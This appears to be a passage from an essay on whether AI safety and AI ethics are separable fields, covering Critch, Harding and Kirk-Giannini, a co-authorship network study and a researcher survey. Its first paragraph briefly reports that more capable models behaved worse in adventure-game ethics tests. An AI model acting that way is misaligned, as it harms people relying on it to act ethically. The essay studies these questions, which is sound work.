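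However, the results don't support keeping ethics out. Scores on the three main bias tests were among the least correlated with capability, while scores on alignment tests, which sound more technical, mostly correlated with it. So did scores on two tests that researchers use to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. On the ethics tests, more capable models knew more about what people consider wrong, but they did not behave better. In the adventure games that Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss, they tended to behave worse.

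A test's high correlation with general capability doesn't prove that it has nothing to do with safety. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it was larger. Ren and colleagues want to reserve "safety research" for work that makes models safer than greater capability alone would. That is a sensible rule for deciding where to direct effort, since it steers researchers towards problems that more capable models would still have. But the rule doesn't determine whether a product will hurt anyone. Khlaaf draws a similar distinction between safety and doing what the designers intended.

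Narrow terms also invite abuse. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that a system can pass as "safe AI" while doing structural harm, such as reinforcing social inequality, as long as the harm isn't visible. A lender could advertise a model as safe because it never insults customers or leaks passwords, even if it charges people in poor districts more for no good reason. If "safety" didn't require the lender to reveal how the model set its prices, few people would find out.

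### Critch on words and consequences

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the vague terms survive because it is easier to build a large alliance around a word that means different things to different people. One person joins a campaign for "AI safety" to prevent human extinction, another joins to stop chatbots from using slurs, and a company joins because it wants a reliable product. A precise slogan would lose at least one of them, so the alliance has a reason to keep the word vague. Critch calls these "conflationary alliances" and lists "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety" among the terms they blur. People who want to keep the ideas separate have to make an effort, because their allies benefit when the ideas are confused.

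This supports separating technical defence from everything else, but Critch also rejects the idea that some technical research is bound to help humanity whoever uses it. An AI system that follows its user's intentions will help a user who intends to build something dangerous. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next one faster. Even a truthful system can answer questions from someone with a reckless project. Companies also use advances in alignment almost immediately to release products sooner, because customers like systems that do what they ask.

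Critch therefore wants technical researchers to have an explicit social model, meaning a worked-out view of who will use their results and how. A researcher who has found a better way to make models follow instructions might consider which companies will adopt it first, whether it will speed up competition between them, and what they will do with the time it saves. The answers may be reassuring, as Critch thinks that faster progress could sometimes make people safer, and was happy that the public got access to GPT-4 quickly. But researchers can't get these answers from the code, and Critch admits to having no simple method for finding them.

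The two parts of Critch's position are consistent. A researcher who uses "safety" loosely can assume that a safer model makes for a safer world and never ask whether it does. Precise language separates the claim that a model is safer from the claim that the world is safer, which then needs its own evidence. The content of a technical result stays as neutral as it was, but researchers can no longer comfortably ignore its effects.

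### The case for one field

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, draw the opposite conclusion about how to organise the work. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. One field would then cover bias, invasions of privacy and help with terrorism. They reject narrower definitions that restrict AI safety either to catastrophes caused by future systems or to the methods of safety engineering.

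Part of their case rests on the field as it already exists. Much of its central research, such as work on making models resist attack, consists of experiments on current models and isn't tied to any particular kind of harm. Different harms can also share a cause. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training data contained both. A definition that put these two harms in different fields would hide their shared cause.

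Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks all projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two rank projects the same way but first exclude some, either because the harm isn't catastrophic or because the method isn't engineering. They argue that excluding projects can't improve on ranking them all by merit, and that it silences experts whom politicians ought to hear. They add that if "safety" covers only distant catastrophes, companies can talk about it a great deal while resisting regulation of the products they sell now.

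People who worry about catastrophe may fear that their work would lose priority in a merged field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its *automatic* priority. If pandemic prevention would reduce harm the most, it would still come first. They suspect that work on catastrophes does not have more merit than other work, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

The weak point is the ranking, because somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is before comparing a project that might prevent 10,000 wrongful loan refusals with one that lowers the chance of a pandemic by one in a million. The imaginary community that ranks by merit has already made that decision correctly, but a real one would have to argue about it. Specialists who never have to settle it might get more done. Medicine is one field, yet hospitals keep cardiology and oncology in separate departments. The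 British government could likewise accept the whole definition and still assign bias to a different office. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would resist this, at least inside companies, where they think ethics and safety should not have separate teams.

Their single field also leaves out a good deal of ethics. They note that AI safety research generally assumes that a given outcome is harmful and measurable. Work that questions those assumptions often falls outside the field, as does work on who should hold power over AI and on justice for people it has already harmed. An engineer who wants to leave moral disputes to others could therefore join the merged field, provided someone else decided which harms to add to its list.

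### How divided the researchers are

In practice, AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller searched about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of either field, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Only 9.5% of these contained terms from both fields. Among researchers with more than one paper, 83.1% of co-authorship links were within safety or within ethics.

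The overall figure is higher than the one for either group, which was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. This looks like a mistake but isn't one. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, the group figures imply about 36 between the groups and 77 between two ethics researchers. The share that stays inside a group is then

(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83%.

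Each group's own figure is lower than the overall one because the 36 mixed collaborations count against both groups, but only once in the total. If people had paired up at random, the within-group share would have been about half, so the divide is large. But the calculation has no separate category for researchers who have published on both subjects, and they make up 51% of the people in the network. They seem either to have been left out or to have been assigned to one side, so 83% may overstate the divide.

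Another of the study's main results is weaker. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections between the groups to 5% of papers, and conclude that the link is fragile. In their detailed results, however, they count authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have many co-authors, as in most sciences. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

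Records of who writes papers together don't show whether the work itself is separable, because one person's results can depend on another's even if the two never collaborate. The people who design an aircraft's brakes may never write a paper with those who design its engines, but both need to know the aircraft's weight. Two mathematicians may also publish together on unrelated problems because they share an office. People who want to keep ethics out could therefore cite the 83% as proof that safety research manages perfectly well alone, while their opponents could cite it as proof that safety researchers are missing something.

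To find out whether technical defence can be separated from ethics, researchers would have to change one and see whether the other changes. Xu and colleagues made a classifier harder to attack and found that it protected some classes much better than others. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that would produce more evidence of this kind, for example by requiring a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating groups fairly. If engineers kept finding that improving security made fairness worse, or the reverse, they could not leave the two to separate teams, even if those teams rarely wrote papers together.

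The survey by Bo and colleagues gives some idea of why researchers stay apart. They asked 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics about research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments. Every group valued such research more than it practised it, but technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. They also asked how useful different methods would be against four dangers. For a serious danger that already exists, technical researchers rated studies with human subjects 0.42 points more useful than other methods, according to the statistical model, compared with 0.74 points for researchers who study AI's place in society. For a serious future danger, such as human extinction, the estimate for technical researchers fell to 0.09 points.

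Most respondents came from a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they were probably more open to such work than the average engineer. Research with people is also different from ethics. It can show that a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier, but not how much loneliness a company should accept in return for a helpful product.

Respondents rated lack of time and money well above doubts about the methods as obstacles to doing more of it. One technical researcher had to abandon a planned experiment on how people work with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another interviewee estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000.
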